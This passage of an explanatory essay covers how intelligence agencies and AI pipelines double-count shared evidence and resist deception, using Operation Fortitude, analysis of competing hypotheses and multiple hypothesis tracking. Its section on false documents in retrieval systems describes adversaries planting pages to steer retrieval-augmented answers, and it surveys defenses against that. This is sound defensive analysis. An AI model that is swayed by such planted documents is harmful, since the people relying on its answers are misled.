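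Search tools can also add duplicates. Many cut documents into overlapping pieces, so one passage can come back as several supporting passages, as *Self-Conditioned Positional HNSW for Overlap-Aware Retrieval in Chunked-Document RAG Systems* (2026) points out. Other tools reward repetition by design. *CARA* (2026) ranks an item higher when several search agents find it, and *TRACE* (2026) does much the same for documents that answer several sub-questions, describing such a document as "convergent evidence". This is a reasonable way to judge relevance, but if four searches find the journalist's article about the ammunition, the system still has only one article, and a model that treats the ranking as a measure of truth will give it too much weight.

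### Tagging and subtracting what reports share

One remedy is to track provenance, the record of where information came from and what was done to it. Each report carries a tag for the original observation, and every summary, translation or quotation of the report keeps that tag. The benchmark in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) counts each original observation once, however many reports are based on it. A new observation by the same source still counts as additional evidence.

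Models do not reliably use such information, even when they understand it. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 medical papers, some of which reported on the same clinical trial. On three topics, it picked out the paper from an independent trial in all 30 attempts. But when it weighed the evidence in separate calls, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15. On two later topics, telling it to group papers by trial cut this error from four in five attempts to none. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error every time even with the instruction. The set of topics is small, but the results suggest that ordinary software, rather than the model, should do the counting from the tags.

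Telling a model to count each source once can also make it discard evidence. Shao and colleagues gave six models puzzles with two sources and three reports from each, and stated how reliable and how dependent the reports were. When reports from one source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without the instruction. With it, they counted each source once as told, and their answers had a root-mean-square error of about 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, which tended to overcount, also did worse with the instruction when errors were independent, but did much better with it when the reports were pure copies. In an exploratory run that described the dependence only in words, Opus and Sol matched the exact answer in fewer than half the puzzles. Agencies will usually lack numbers too, because nobody can tell them how strongly two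 informants' errors correlate.

If two systems can identify the evidence they share, they can avoid counting it twice. Suppose one station's evidence favors an attack 15 to 1, with a factor of 5 from a shared report and 3 from its own report. Another station's evidence favors an attack 10 to 1, with the same factor of 5 from the shared report and 2 from its own. Multiplying the two totals gives 150, and dividing by the shared 5 gives the correct 30. With prior odds of 1 to 10, the odds of an attack are then 3 to 1, whereas double counting would have made them 15 to 1. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends a related approach, in which systems exchange the new information in their measurements instead of their full conclusions. Both approaches need a record of what the systems have already exchanged, which is difficult to maintain once many of them share estimates. *Dual Approach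 to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes partial knowledge of such overlap as an active research area.

### Covariance intersection

When nobody knows how much two estimates share, engineers can use covariance intersection, a method that Julier and Uhlmann published in 1997. It combines estimates x₁ and x₂, such as two positions for the armored column, whose uncertainties are P₁ and P₂:

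P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1−ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1−ω)P₂⁻¹x₂)

P is the variance of the error when the estimate is a single number. For a position on a map, it is a covariance matrix, which records the uncertainty in each direction. The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the system usually chooses it to minimize the fused uncertainty.

Suppose two estimates of the column's distance along a road each have variance 4. The usual rule for independent estimates adds their precisions, 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, which gives a combined variance of 2. Covariance intersection gives 4 for any weight ω, because ω/4 + (1−ω)/4 is always 1/4. The true variance of the estimates' average is 2(1+ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, the true variance is 3, so the independent rule's figure is a third too low and covariance intersection's is a third too high.

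The method is more useful when the estimates have different strengths. Suppose one sensor has variance 1 east–west and 16 north–south, and another has the reverse. With ω at one half, covariance intersection gives about 1.9 in both directions, a large improvement on either sensor alone. It guarantees that the fused estimate will not be overconfident, provided the inputs were not. However, the method is cautious because, as *State Estimation* (2026) explains, it treats all the data as totally correlated and cannot use any independent information they contain.

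Covariance intersection doesn't apply directly to a choice between exercise, bluff and attack, but a rough equivalent is to average the weights of the reports on a logarithmic scale instead of adding them. Three reports of 5 to 1 then count as 5 to 1 together. Neither method can correct a false source. If both sensors are tracking a decoy, the fused estimate will give the decoy's position with a suitably wide margin of error.

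### What two AI pipelines would have to separate

These remedies keep a system from overvaluing agreement. To make agreement stronger evidence, an agency has to separate the pipelines themselves, which can share an error at any of the stages in the table below. An embedding (fifth row) is a list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning, which search software uses to find related passages.

| Stage | What both channels get wrong if they share it | What the second channel needs |
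|---|---|---|
| Collection | Neither sees the rail yard, or both rely on one informant | Its own sensor requests and informants |
| Selection | A filter buries the field-hospital intercept for both | A different filter, or a sample of what the first one rejected |
| Translation | Both read "drill" | The original audio and another translator |
| Extraction | Both receive "40 tanks" with no mention of decoys | The original images and its own database |
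| Embedding and search index | The same documents stay hidden from both | Its own way of dividing, encoding and ranking documents |
| Training data | Both models learned the same mistake before any report arrived | Models and filters that learned from different data |

Training data is probably the easiest shared source to overlook. Two filters from different companies will rank the same intercept low if both learned from what the same analysts opened. Bara also notes that a model asked only to paraphrase a report may add something from its training. If two models learned the same false claim in training, each could add it to a report and appear to confirm the other, and no provenance tag would show the common origin.

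An agency that runs the same extraction model twice should expect many of the same mistakes both times. When the model in Bara's experiment read one memo repeatedly, its reading errors correlated at 0.72, and averaging 32 readings reduced the variance of the error by only 18 percent compared with a single reading. Even with correct source tags, intervals contained the true figure as little as 85 percent of the time. Adjusting for the correlated reading errors brought this back to 94 or 95 percent.

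### How much a different search or source changes the answer

Recent tests suggest that the search stage considerably affects how well AI research agents perform. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) kept the document collection fixed and replaced keyword search with a stronger method based on embeddings, which significantly raised accuracy for all the models. In *SAGE* (2026), however, the agent SearchR1-32B did markedly better with keyword search on short questions, and the gap between keyword search and one embedding method narrowed on open-ended questions. That agent made only 1.1 to 1.2 searches per question, so it had little chance to recover from a poor first search.

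One embedding method, ReasonIR, found relevant documents much better than keyword search in the first test but did substantially worse in the second. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) found that the size of the embedding model did not determine search quality, so choosing a bigger model won't settle the choice either. Because the better method varies with the task, there is a case for using a different method in each of two channels. But these tests compared accuracy, so an agency would still have to measure how correlated the two methods' errors are.

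The evidence for varying the sources is clearer. Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and changed how many memos they came from. When all 16 came from one memo and the system treated them as independent, its 95 percent intervals contained the true figure 40 percent of the time. When each report came from a different memo, the intervals contained it 93 percent of the time. However, Bara built the memos so that their errors were independent. Real sources may share errors, as when informants in one garrison town have all heard the same rumor.

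### The price of separation

A full second pipeline means paying twice for storage, software and linguists, and the two pipelines often compete for the same satellite. The combined answer also has to wait for the slower pipeline. If the second linguist needs four hours with the audio, a warning that was ready at dawn from the first pipeline may have to wait until mid-morning or go out unchecked. No agency could run two full pipelines for each of 1,000 targets a day. It seems more sensible to reserve them for a few questions where a shared mistake would be very damaging, and to separate only the weakest stages for the rest.

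Separation can also keep information from people who need it. If only the first channel receives the field-hospital intercept, the second may dismiss an attack for lack of evidence the agency already has. As a compromise, each channel could record its judgment before the two exchange evidence, but this takes longer and each may be reluctant to revise what it has written. Warnings about a source, however, should go immediately to every channel that uses it. Curveball's reports circulated throughout the intelligence agencies while the CIA kept the doubts about his handling to itself.

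Secrecy makes overlap hard to check, because two agencies that protect their informants' names may not realize that they are paying the same person. Bara suggests that cryptography might let them prove, without revealing names, that their source lists do not overlap, but leaves this for future work. Such a proof would depend on accurate lists, and an informant who sells the same story to both agencies has good reason to give each a different name.

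## Corroboration across sources as a defense against deception

False corroboration can be accidental, as when an informant tells three people the same story, but an army preparing an attack usually intends to deceive and can choose what reaches each sensor and source. Suppose a garrison commander wants the neighboring country to expect an exercise. If all of that country's intelligence passes through one fusion pipeline, his deception only has to work on that pipeline. He can stage a harmless-looking departure for the satellite, and if the software discards items that don't fit the leading explanation, it will also discard evidence of his mistakes.

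Corroboration means checking a claim against evidence of another kind from another source. It makes deception harder because the deceiver has to make several kinds of false evidence agree. A commander who wants to pass off an attack as an exercise would need radio traffic that sounds like an exercise, informants who believe it is one, and a rail yard with no ammunition in it. The rail yard is probably the hardest to arrange, since an army about to attack needs the ammunition.

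### What a third channel adds

Suppose an adversary has a 10 percent chance of compromising any one channel, for example by turning an informant. If the compromises are independent, he controls all three channels with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. Now add a 5 percent chance of a single event that compromises every channel at once, such as a break-in to the network they share. The probability that he controls all three becomes

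0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

which is about fifty times higher.

| Channels | All compromised, independent events only | All compromised, with a 5% shared event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

The second channel greatly reduces the risk, the third reduces it by less than one percentage point, and adding more cannot bring it below 5 percent. With three channels, halving the chance of the shared event would reduce the risk to about 2.6 percent.

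This affects how reassuring unanimous reports should be. Suppose an attack has a prior probability of 10 percent, compromised channels always report an exercise, and the others always report the truth. If all three channels report an exercise, the remaining chance of an attack is about 1 in 9,000 if channels can only be compromised independently, but about 1 in 180 if a shared event could also compromise them all. These inputs are invented. In practice, the chance of a shared event is the hardest to estimate, because a successful shared compromise produces no disagreement to count.

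### Fortitude and manufactured agreement

In 1944 the Allies produced this kind of agreement on a large scale with Operation Fortitude, their plan to mislead Germany about where and when they would invade Europe. Its southern half aimed to convince the German command that the main landing would come at the Pas de Calais, the French coast nearest England, and that the Normandy landing on June 6 was only an initial attack. The army supposedly preparing to land at Calais was the First United States Army Group, a partly fictitious force in southeast England under General Patton.

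Germany had three main ways to observe the preparations: aerial reconnaissance, spies and signals intelligence. As Ricklefs describes in *Fortitude South*, the Allies fed false information to all three. They built dummy tanks, oil depots and landing craft, and their signals units broadcast scripted traffic based on recordings of real exercises. The British security service, MI5, controlled the German spies in England.

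MI5 also had its agents confirm one another's reports. According to *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001), the agent code-named Garbo reported in late April that two American divisions had moved to the Dover area, although one was still in Wales and the other in southwest England. A few days later Brutus, another controlled agent, reported the same move, and German intelligence took it as confirmed. Garbo also had 27 invented sub-agents. By May, German intelligence believed the Allies had 79 divisions in Britain, when they had 52.

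True reports made the false ones more convincing. J. C. Masterman, whose committee supplied the agents with their material, explains this in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972), an official account he wrote in 1945. When real divisions reached France, the Germans could check from prisoners that the agents had described those units correctly, which inclined them to believe the reports about units still in England. An AI system that weights sources by their past accuracy would have given Garbo's reports more weight for the same reason. The British were also decrypting German messages, so they could see which stories Germany believed and revise the rest. An adversary who can read a fusion system's assessments would have a similar advantage, so an agency has to protect those assessments as carefully as its sources.

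Shortly before midnight on June 8, Garbo reported that Normandy was a diversion. Tavares recounts that the message reached Hitler, who halted an armored division's move to Normandy. A German agent in Stockholm whom MI5 did not control had reached the same conclusion through his own contacts, so even a separate source failed to expose the error. According to Masterman, about seven divisions stayed near the Pas de Calais for two weeks. The deception was not the only cause, because Hitler was already inclined to expect the attack there, and Masterman thought it pointless to argue over which channel had contributed most.

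The need for corroboration delayed the Allies' deception. In 1943 members of Masterman's committee thought agents could invent seven to ten divisions only if radio traffic supported their reports. There were too few people to produce that traffic, and the false order of battle made little progress until the following winter. If Germany had believed its agents without checking the radio, the Allies could have fooled it months earlier.

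Controlling many channels also meant that the discovery of one agent could expose the whole Allied deception. If Germany had realized that an agent was under British control, it could have worked out from his false messages that the target was Normandy. For a time the planners wanted to use only Garbo's network. Then in May 1944 Germany seized one of its own intelligence officers, code-named Artist, who knew that the agent Tricycle was working for the British. MI5 had to shut down Tricycle's group weeks before the invasion. A defender who finds that one source is false can exploit this weakness by rechecking every source that agreed with it on the same point.

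Germany did catch part of the deception. Ricklefs notes that its pilots recognized and avoided nearly all the fake airfields. That gave them reason to wonder whether the landing craft were fake too. But Germany had several competing intelligence agencies with few checks on one another, which would have made it harder for such doubts to spread. The northern half of the plan was meant to fool German radio units in Norway, but those units had moved to Finland to work against the Soviets. An agency that lists its channels should therefore also check whether anyone is using them.

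### Adding deception to the list of hypotheses

Better collection might not have helped the German analysts. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) reviews psychological research and concludes that extra information usually makes analysts more confident but not more accurate, because they fit it into what they already believe. In Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968, which Heuer cites, deception succeeded in 91 percent of the cases where it was tried, even though the victims always had some warning. The true success rate is probably lower, since a deception that nobody noticed or believed may leave little for historians to find. Still, 79 percent of the cases exploited something the victim already expected, as an attack disguised as the garrison's ninth spring exercise would.

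False information can keep influencing people after they learn that it is false. In experiments Heuer describes, people kept their impressions after researchers told them the evidence had been made up. He also says the British once tried to discredit one of their own double agent to make the others look better, but the Germans went on trusting him however blatantly he behaved. Heuer suggests rethinking a problem from scratch, though he knew of no experiment showing that people can do it. This is easier with software, because an agency that has kept provenance records can delete a discredited source and everything derived from it, then rerun the analysis with a model that has not seen the deleted material.

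Telling analysts to be more suspicious can backfire. An analyst who doubts all the evidence has to rely on preconceptions, and will most readily dismiss whatever contradicts them, which at the garrison would be the intercept about the field hospital. Almost any evidence can also be made to fit a deception hypothesis. Heuer instead advises analysts to write out hypotheses with and without deception, list what they would expect to see under each, and ask whether anyone could have seen the missing evidence. For questions too large for one analyst, he suggests a separate staff to make the case for deception.

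Stech and Elsässer (2004) turned this advice into a procedure in *Midway Revisited*. They start from analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which scores each piece of evidence against every hypothesis, and add hypotheses in which the adversary is hiding or faking something. Analysts estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true and if it were false. The second estimate matters most against a deceiver, who will supply evidence that usually accompanies an attack but can appear without one. In practice, analysts have to ask what a source would report if the adversary controlled it.

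Suppose the agency puts the chance of an exercise at 60 percent, a bluff at 25 and an attack at 15, and an informant reports soldiers loading ammunition. The chance of such a report might be 80 percent before an attack and 5 percent during an exercise. A bluffing commander wants someone to see the loading, so the chance during a bluff might be 60 percent. The report then raises the chance of an attack to 40 percent and of a bluff to 50. An analyst who had left out the bluff, and kept the other two in the same proportion, would have put the chance of an attack at 80 percent.

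The best evidence is therefore something the commander must do for a real attack but would not bother to do for show. Stech and Elsässer's software ranks possible observations this way, separating those an adversary must hide from those he might fake and those that are uninformative. Sensors can then go where they are most useful, which at the garrison might mean monitoring blood supplies rather than tanks.

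Stech and Elsässer also distinguish local deception, such as a broken sensor or an informant who lies for money, from global deception, which an adversary coordinates. One false report can look the same in both cases, but a coordinated campaign should leave a consistent pattern across sensors and over time, while unrelated faults should not. They draw here on R. V. Jones, a wartime British scientific intelligence officer, who advised checking whether data vary as much as genuine data normally do. Three informants who all count exactly 40 vehicles before dawn may deserve less trust than three who count 36, 41 and 44. Jones also recommended experiments that force the adversary to reveal something. Before the Battle of Midway in June 1942, American forces broadcast that the island was short of water. The Japanese then reported that their target "AF" was short of water, which confirmed that AF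 was Midway.

Stech and Elsässer tested the procedure on that same battle, in which American carriers ambushed a Japanese fleet. Their model gave an ambush a 9 percent probability at the start, 70 percent on the evidence Japan had in May, and 98 percent by June 3. These figures show little about how well the method would work on a live case, because they chose the starting values and likelihoods knowing who had won. A simple count of the evidence favored an ambush by much less, with 9 items for it and 7 against, compared with 8 for and 9 against the scenario Japan had planned for. One item for an ambush was a scout's sighting of the American carriers on the morning of the battle.

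### False documents in retrieval systems

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which search software finds documents and a language model answers from them. An adversary who can publish web pages, or get material into a data vendor's collection, can try to get false documents retrieved. If the model reads all the retrieved documents together, a few false ones can sway the whole answer.

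An early defense had the model answer from each document separately, then combined the answers. If two of ten documents are false, they can spoil at most two of the ten answers. When *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) tested this on GPT-3.5 and two other models of that period, the attack success rate fell from over 90 percent to about 10 percent. Without an attack, the method answered 71 percent of one set of questions correctly, compared with 69 percent for ordinary retrieval. It could also guarantee a correct answer to 38 percent of the questions no matter how an adversary worded a limited number of false documents, while ordinary retrieval could not guarantee any.

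Running the model once per document takes a lot of computation. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that combines the documents before the model answers. It forms many small groups of retrieved texts and represents each group as a point whose position reflects the group's meaning. Then it finds the tightest cluster containing more than half of the points and builds a summary from the group at the center. With 20 percent of the retrieved texts corrupted, the system answered 71 percent of questions correctly on one dataset and gave the adversary's answer 1 percent of the time.

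The guarantee behind this method holds only while most of the groups are free of false documents. Ten documents form 45 possible pairs. Two false documents leave 28 of those pairs clean, but three leave only 21, and the guarantee fails. Even when it holds, it limits only how far false documents can shift the summary's meaning and does not ensure a correct answer. Tan and colleagues argue that corrupting so large a share of a database would cost too much. That seems reasonable for popular subjects, but a search on an obscure garrison might return only four genuine documents, and a state that could invent 27 sub-agents for Garbo could presumably produce three false web pages.

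Other defenses rely on the model's own knowledge to spot false documents. Tan and colleagues point out that these work poorly when the model knows little about the subject. This will be common in intelligence, where reports often cover events that happened after the model was trained, such as troops leaving a garrison that morning.

*GuardRAG* (2026) looks instead for signs of coordination. False documents planted to support one claim tend to resemble each other more closely than genuine ones do, so the software groups the retrieved documents by meaning and removes suspicious clusters. This is similar to Stech and Elsässer's search for global deception. Honest reports of one event may also resemble each other, so the software could remove them too. Such grouping can also reflect wording more than origin, as it did in Bara's experiment.

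All of these defenses protect the majority or remove what looks abnormal. They would help against a few planted stories about an exercise. But if nine documents describe an exercise and one accurate report describes an attack, a majority method will treat the accurate report much like a planted one. An agency could keep the outvoted answer and its source in a separate record for analysts. The method that answers from each document makes this easy.

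### One object in front of several sensors

Sensors that work on different principles can still share a weakness. A camera records light, while a lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Darkness blinds an ordinary camera but not a lidar, so using both helps against many accidental faults. But both respond to an object's surface and shape, so one suitable object can mislead the two sensors together. The fusion software may then report high confidence because they agree. In the earlier arithmetic, such an object belongs in the 5 percent term, which a second camera or lidar won't remove.

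Adding more sensors of the same type is an even weaker check. Ricklefs reports that on D-Day, Allied aircraft flew slowly advancing patterns while dropping radar-reflecting strips to imitate a fleet moving toward the Pas de Calais at eight knots. Every radar station in range would have shown the same false fleet. Allied bombers had deliberately spared key radar and radio intercept sites so that the Germans would pick up the deception. A sensor that keeps working when others nearby don't may therefore deserve some suspicion.

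A better check measures something that the false object doesn't reproduce. An inflatable tank may look like a real one in camera and lidar data, but it produces no engine heat and leaves no tracks unless someone adds them. The Allies made vehicle tracks around their dummies, so no single extra measurement is decisive, but each one adds a detail that the deceiver has to reproduce.

### True warnings from a single source

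Requiring a second source can mean discarding the only warning. Some of the most important intelligence comes from a single well-placed person, and an attacker who keeps secrets well will leave little for a second source to find. Whaley's research, as Heuer reports it, includes ten cases in which an enemy obtained detailed plans before an attack. The enemy believed all five sets of fabricated plans and dismissed four of the five genuine sets as fabrications. Ten cases are few, but they suggest that people often suspect the wrong reports. In November 1977, for example, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely a deception to cover an attack.

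The objection holds if an agency uses corroboration as a filter, but it is weaker if corroboration only changes how confident the agency is. Suppose an attack has a 5 percent probability, and one informant gives a warning that is five times as likely if an attack is coming as if one is not. The probability rises to about 21 percent. If moving a reserve brigade costs a twentieth of the losses it would prevent in an attack, the move is worth making at any probability above 5 percent, so the government can act on the warning without believing that an attack is likely.

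Missing corroboration should lower confidence only if some channel was in a position to supply it. If a working sensor at the rail yard would have detected the loading nine times in ten and recorded nothing, the 21 percent would fall to about 3 percent. But no sensor covers the rail yard, so the lack of a report from there isn't evidence. A fusion system that marks a report "uncorroborated" should also record which channels were observing and could have detected the activity. Otherwise an analyst can't tell whether a warning was contradicted or never checked.

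Acting on single warnings is also risky, because an adversary can supply false ones. Heuer describes a deceiver who provokes several alerts when no attack is coming, so that watch officers will be skeptical of the real one. Eight harmless springs at the garrison could have made them skeptical even if nobody planned it. An agency should therefore favor precautions it can sustain every spring, such as moving one brigade or pointing a satellite at the rail yard.

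## Multiple hypothesis tracking in sensor fusion

A government that acts on an uncorroborated warning still doesn't know which explanation is true, so its fusion system needs to keep the rival explanations until better evidence arrives. Engineers who track ships and aircraft have had a method for this since the late 1970s. Multiple hypothesis tracking (MHT) keeps several explanations of which object produced which sensor detection until later data distinguish between them. At the garrison, MHT would apply to the matching step, where the software had to count the column seen before dawn and the one detected at noon as one battalion or two.

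### Which detection belongs to which object

Each radar scan returns a set of positions without identifying the objects that produced them. A position may come from an object the software is already tracking, from a new object, or from a false alarm such as a breaking wave. Data association is the task of working out the source of each position. It is easy when objects are far apart. It becomes very difficult when the distance between them is similar to the error in measuring or predicting their positions, as McMillan and Lim (1990) explain in *Data Association Algorithms for Multiple Target Tracking*, a report for Canada's defense department.

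Even a few detections can be explained in many ways. McMillan and Lim count the possible explanations for a case with two known objects and three new detections. One detection could belong to either object, and the other two could belong only to object 2. Any of the three could also be a new object or a false alarm. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, but 8 of them assign object 2 more than one detection, which standard trackers don't allow, so 28 remain. If every later scan also multiplied the count by 28, there would be 784 explanations after two scans and more than 17 million after five.

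### Reid's algorithm

Donald Reid, an engineer at Lockheed, published his multiple hypothesis tracking (MHT) algorithm in 1979. Navies at the time were trying to follow ships across oceans with only occasional sightings, and a ship's position often wasn't enough to tell which ship it was. Reid proposed delaying that decision until better identifying data came in. In *Birth Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (Chong and Reid, 2024), an interview, he admits that he never had a complete tracking program, only enough code to make the paper's figures. By the time of Blackman's *Multiple hypothesis tracking for multiple target tracking* (2004), engineers generally preferred MHT for data association in modern trackers. Coraluppi (2024), in *Distributed MHT and Extensions*, still calls it the leading approach in operational use.

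For each hypothesis it has kept, the algorithm first predicts where every known object will be at the next scan. Suppose it expects the garrison column to be 20 kilometers along the road at noon, with a standard deviation of 5 kilometers, and the new detection is at 30 kilometers.

Gating then rules out pairings that are too far from the prediction. A gate of three standard deviations would extend 15 kilometers either way, so the detection could still be the same column.

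The software then forms new hypotheses by extending each old one with every allowed assignment. In this example, a photograph has already ruled out a false alarm. Hypothesis A is that the noon detection is the garrison column, so there is one battalion. Hypothesis B is that the second sensor missed the garrison column and detected a different one, so there are two battalions.

To score a hypothesis, the software multiplies its previous probability by a factor for each thing it assumes:

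| Assumption | Factor |
|---|---|
| The detection came from a known object | P_D × N(d) |
| The sensor missed a known object | 1 − P_D |
| The detection came from a new object | β_new |
| The detection was a false alarm | β_false |

P_D is the chance that the sensor detects an object that is present. N(d) is the height of the bell curve at distance d from the predicted position, and β_new and β_false are the expected numbers of new objects and false alarms per kilometer of road. Suppose P_D is 0.5 and β_new is 0.009. At 10 kilometers from the prediction, N(d) is about 0.0108. Hypothesis A then scores 0.5 × 0.0108 = 0.0054, and B scores 0.5 × 0.009 = 0.0045. Dividing each score by their sum gives A a probability of 0.55 and B 0.45.

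Someone has to choose β_new, and that choice can decide the outcome before the data come in. If engineers set it ten times lower because no second column had appeared in eight springs, B would start at 8 percent instead of 45.

The last steps keep the number of hypotheses manageable. Pruning deletes the least probable ones. McMillan and Lim list three common rules: deleting everything below a fixed probability, keeping a fixed number of the best, or keeping the best until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. Merging combines hypotheses that lead to nearly the same estimates. The software can also divide the objects into clusters that share no detections and solve each cluster separately. If two clusters have 28 hypotheses each, the software handles 56 in all, whereas a combined list would have 784.

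### What one more scan is worth

Suppose the next image of the noon column shows bridge-laying vehicles, which nobody saw leave the garrison. They are four times as likely to appear if this is a different column. The probability of B becomes

(0.45 × 4) / (0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 1) = 1.8 / 2.35 ≈ 0.77

Hypothesis B, that there are two battalions, is now the better explanation. A tracker that kept only the likelier hypothesis at noon would have deleted B and would now record that the one battalion has bridge layers.

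Nearest-neighbor trackers commit in this way at every scan, keeping the single set of assignments with the smallest total distance and discarding the rest. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* calls the approach fast and effective in relatively unambiguous scenes. But a wrong assignment gives the tracker a poor prediction for the next scan, which makes another wrong assignment more likely. McMillan and Lim doubt that the tracker would recover.

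Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) instead weights each plausible detection by its probability and moves the track toward the weighted mean. In the example, it would move the garrison column up to 5.5 of the 10 kilometers toward the noon detection, to a stretch of road where neither hypothesis places it. The software can widen the stated uncertainty to reflect this, but a commander can't tell from a wide margin around one position that there may be a second column.

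Averaging and choosing both distort the estimated positions of objects that move side by side. Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues (2023) explain in *To Coalesce or to Repel?* that JPDA, which averages, tends to draw neighboring tracks together until they are indistinguishable, while MHT, which chooses, makes them look farther apart than they are. They found that a newer method, belief propagation, greatly reduced the merging and did not push tracks apart. But it also averages, so it preserves separate explanations no better than JPDA does.

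Waiting for more images improves a tracker's accuracy, but some images add more than others. Suppose each new image independently points to the true hypothesis 80 percent of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. Choosing at noon is right 55 percent of the time. Waiting for one image raises this to 80 percent, two images to about 82, and three to about 90. The second image adds little because, if it contradicts the first, the two cancel out and the tracker returns to the noon odds.

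### Track-oriented MHT and N-scan pruning

Each of Reid's hypotheses explains every detection in the scene, so many of them repeat the same tracks. Track-oriented MHT saves work by keeping a tree of possible histories for each object. It assembles these histories into a complete explanation only when somebody needs one, choosing the most probable set of tracks that do not share a detection. Almost all such trackers use N-scan pruning, according to Chong, Mori and Reid's review in the Journal of Advances in Information Fusion's *Special Issue on Multiple-Hypothesis Tracking* (2019). The tracker finds the best current explanation, goes back N scans, and deletes every branch that disagrees with it at that point.

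This sets a deadline for each decision. *Multi-Scan Implementation of the Trajectory Poisson Multi-Bernoulli Mixture Filter* (2019) states the underlying assumption that later data have resolved any ambiguity more than N scans old. If N is 2 and three blurred images follow the noon detection, the software will delete hypothesis B, even though it is still at 45 percent, before a fourth image shows the bridge layers. An adversary who knew the deadline could hide the bridge layers until it passed.

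The deadline also depends on how often the sensor reports. With N at 5, alternatives last less than a minute for a radar that scans every ten seconds and two and a half days for a satellite that passes twice a day. A fusion system that uses both would do better to set the deadline in hours, or to keep any branch above a certain probability regardless of its age.

### Measured gains and computing costs

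Most comparisons of trackers change several things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the value of waiting. *ARC-SORT* (2026) instead tested the same video tracker with and without deferred commitment. The tracker can swap two people's labels after an ambiguous encounter, accepting a short stretch of wrong labels in return for correct ones afterward. On the test videos, deferral raised the score from 61.1 to 62.1 out of 100 for dancers and from 80.8 to 81.8 for athletes. The gain is modest, but the typical ambiguity lasted a single frame. On the validation videos, deferral added 1.5 points for dancers, who produced about 26 ambiguous episodes per sequence, and 0.8 points for athletes, who produced about 3.

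Long gaps in coverage are much harder to handle. Coraluppi reports that in simulations with several objects and large gaps, conventional MHT matched objects to their old tracks no better than chance, so with four objects it was right about a quarter of the time. Keeping hypotheses doesn't help if the next data fit them all equally well. Results improved substantially when he gave the tracker context, such as a flight plan or a learned pattern of movement. At the garrison, the learned pattern would be the exercises held in eight past springs, so context would favor the hypothesis the commander wants his neighbors to believe.

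Several newer methods treat the whole collection of objects as a random finite set, in which both the number of objects and their positions are uncertain. Many produce hypotheses much like Reid's. In the generalized labeled multi-Bernoulli filter (δ-GLMB), each hypothesis specifies exactly which objects exist, so the number of hypotheses grows quickly. The Poisson multi-Bernoulli mixture filter (PMBM) needs fewer hypotheses because it gives each object a probability of existing. Liu and Dai (2026), in *Causal Neural Set Filtering for Online Multi-Target Tracking*, compared these two filters with MHT and two learned trackers, Track-MT3 and their own CNSF. The error score in the table combines position errors with penalties for missed and false objects.

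| Tracker | What it keeps | Mean error | Milliseconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHT | Up to 8 hypotheses | 1.59 | 89 |
| δ-GLMB | Up to 64 hypotheses | 1.09 | 1,615 |
| PMBM | Up to 25 hypotheses | 1.07 | 81 |
| Track-MT3 | The last 20 frames of data | 1.09 | 117 |
| CNSF | One averaged state per object | 0.88 | 31 |

CNSF was the fastest and most accurate, although it keeps no separate hypotheses. Liu and Dai name this as its main limitation, since it has to compress a long-lasting ambiguity into one average. They trained it on simulated scenes of the same three kinds as the test scenes, so its lead could shrink on real data. The MHT version in the comparison was small, and its limit of 8 explanations would discard most of the 28 that McMillan and Lim counted after a single scan.

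*Scaling Data Association for Hypothesis-Oriented MHT* (2019) describes a faster form of Reid's algorithm that can handle hundreds or thousands of hypotheses in real time. In practice, its computing time grows linearly with the number of hypotheses. Balakrishnan, Barik and colleagues report in *GPU-GLMB* (2025) that the random-finite-set methods still need a lot of computation, even with pruning. They are moving one of these methods to graphics processors to see how many hypotheses it can retain.

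Much of the recent progress comes from trackers that choose an association immediately instead of waiting for more data. The tracker in *Track-Detection Link Prediction for Learned Association in Multi-Object Tracking* (Adžemović, 2025) picks the continuation of each track at every frame and consistently beat earlier video trackers. *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* (2025) reports better results than existing methods in every scenario tested, but leaves closely spaced ships, where association is hardest, for future work. An agency that buys the tracker with the best average score may therefore get one that discards alternatives sooner than the software it replaces. The agency should ask suppliers how long the tracker keeps a second-ranked explanation, since accuracy scores don't measure that.

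### Where the method stops

A tracker can represent only the alternatives included in its model. Reid's algorithm can attribute a detection to a known vehicle, a new one or a false alarm, but not to an inflatable decoy. If a dozen of the forty tanks are decoys, they appear as real tanks in every hypothesis. Engineers could add decoys to the model, as they have added cases in which one detection covers two aircraft, but only if someone thinks of the possibility first.

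Most trackers also receive a list of detections instead of the raw signal. *Learning Latent Fields in Multiobject Tracking* (2026) points out that they cannot use information the detector leaves out. If the detector missed a faint second column at dawn, the tracker cannot recover that sighting by waiting.

Multiple hypothesis tracking protects against choosing too early among explanations of the data, but not against errors in the data. All the hypotheses in a tracker depend on the same sensors, so even a thousand of them are not independent sources of evidence. If one sensor's clock is an hour fast, every hypothesis uses the wrong time for that sensor's reports.

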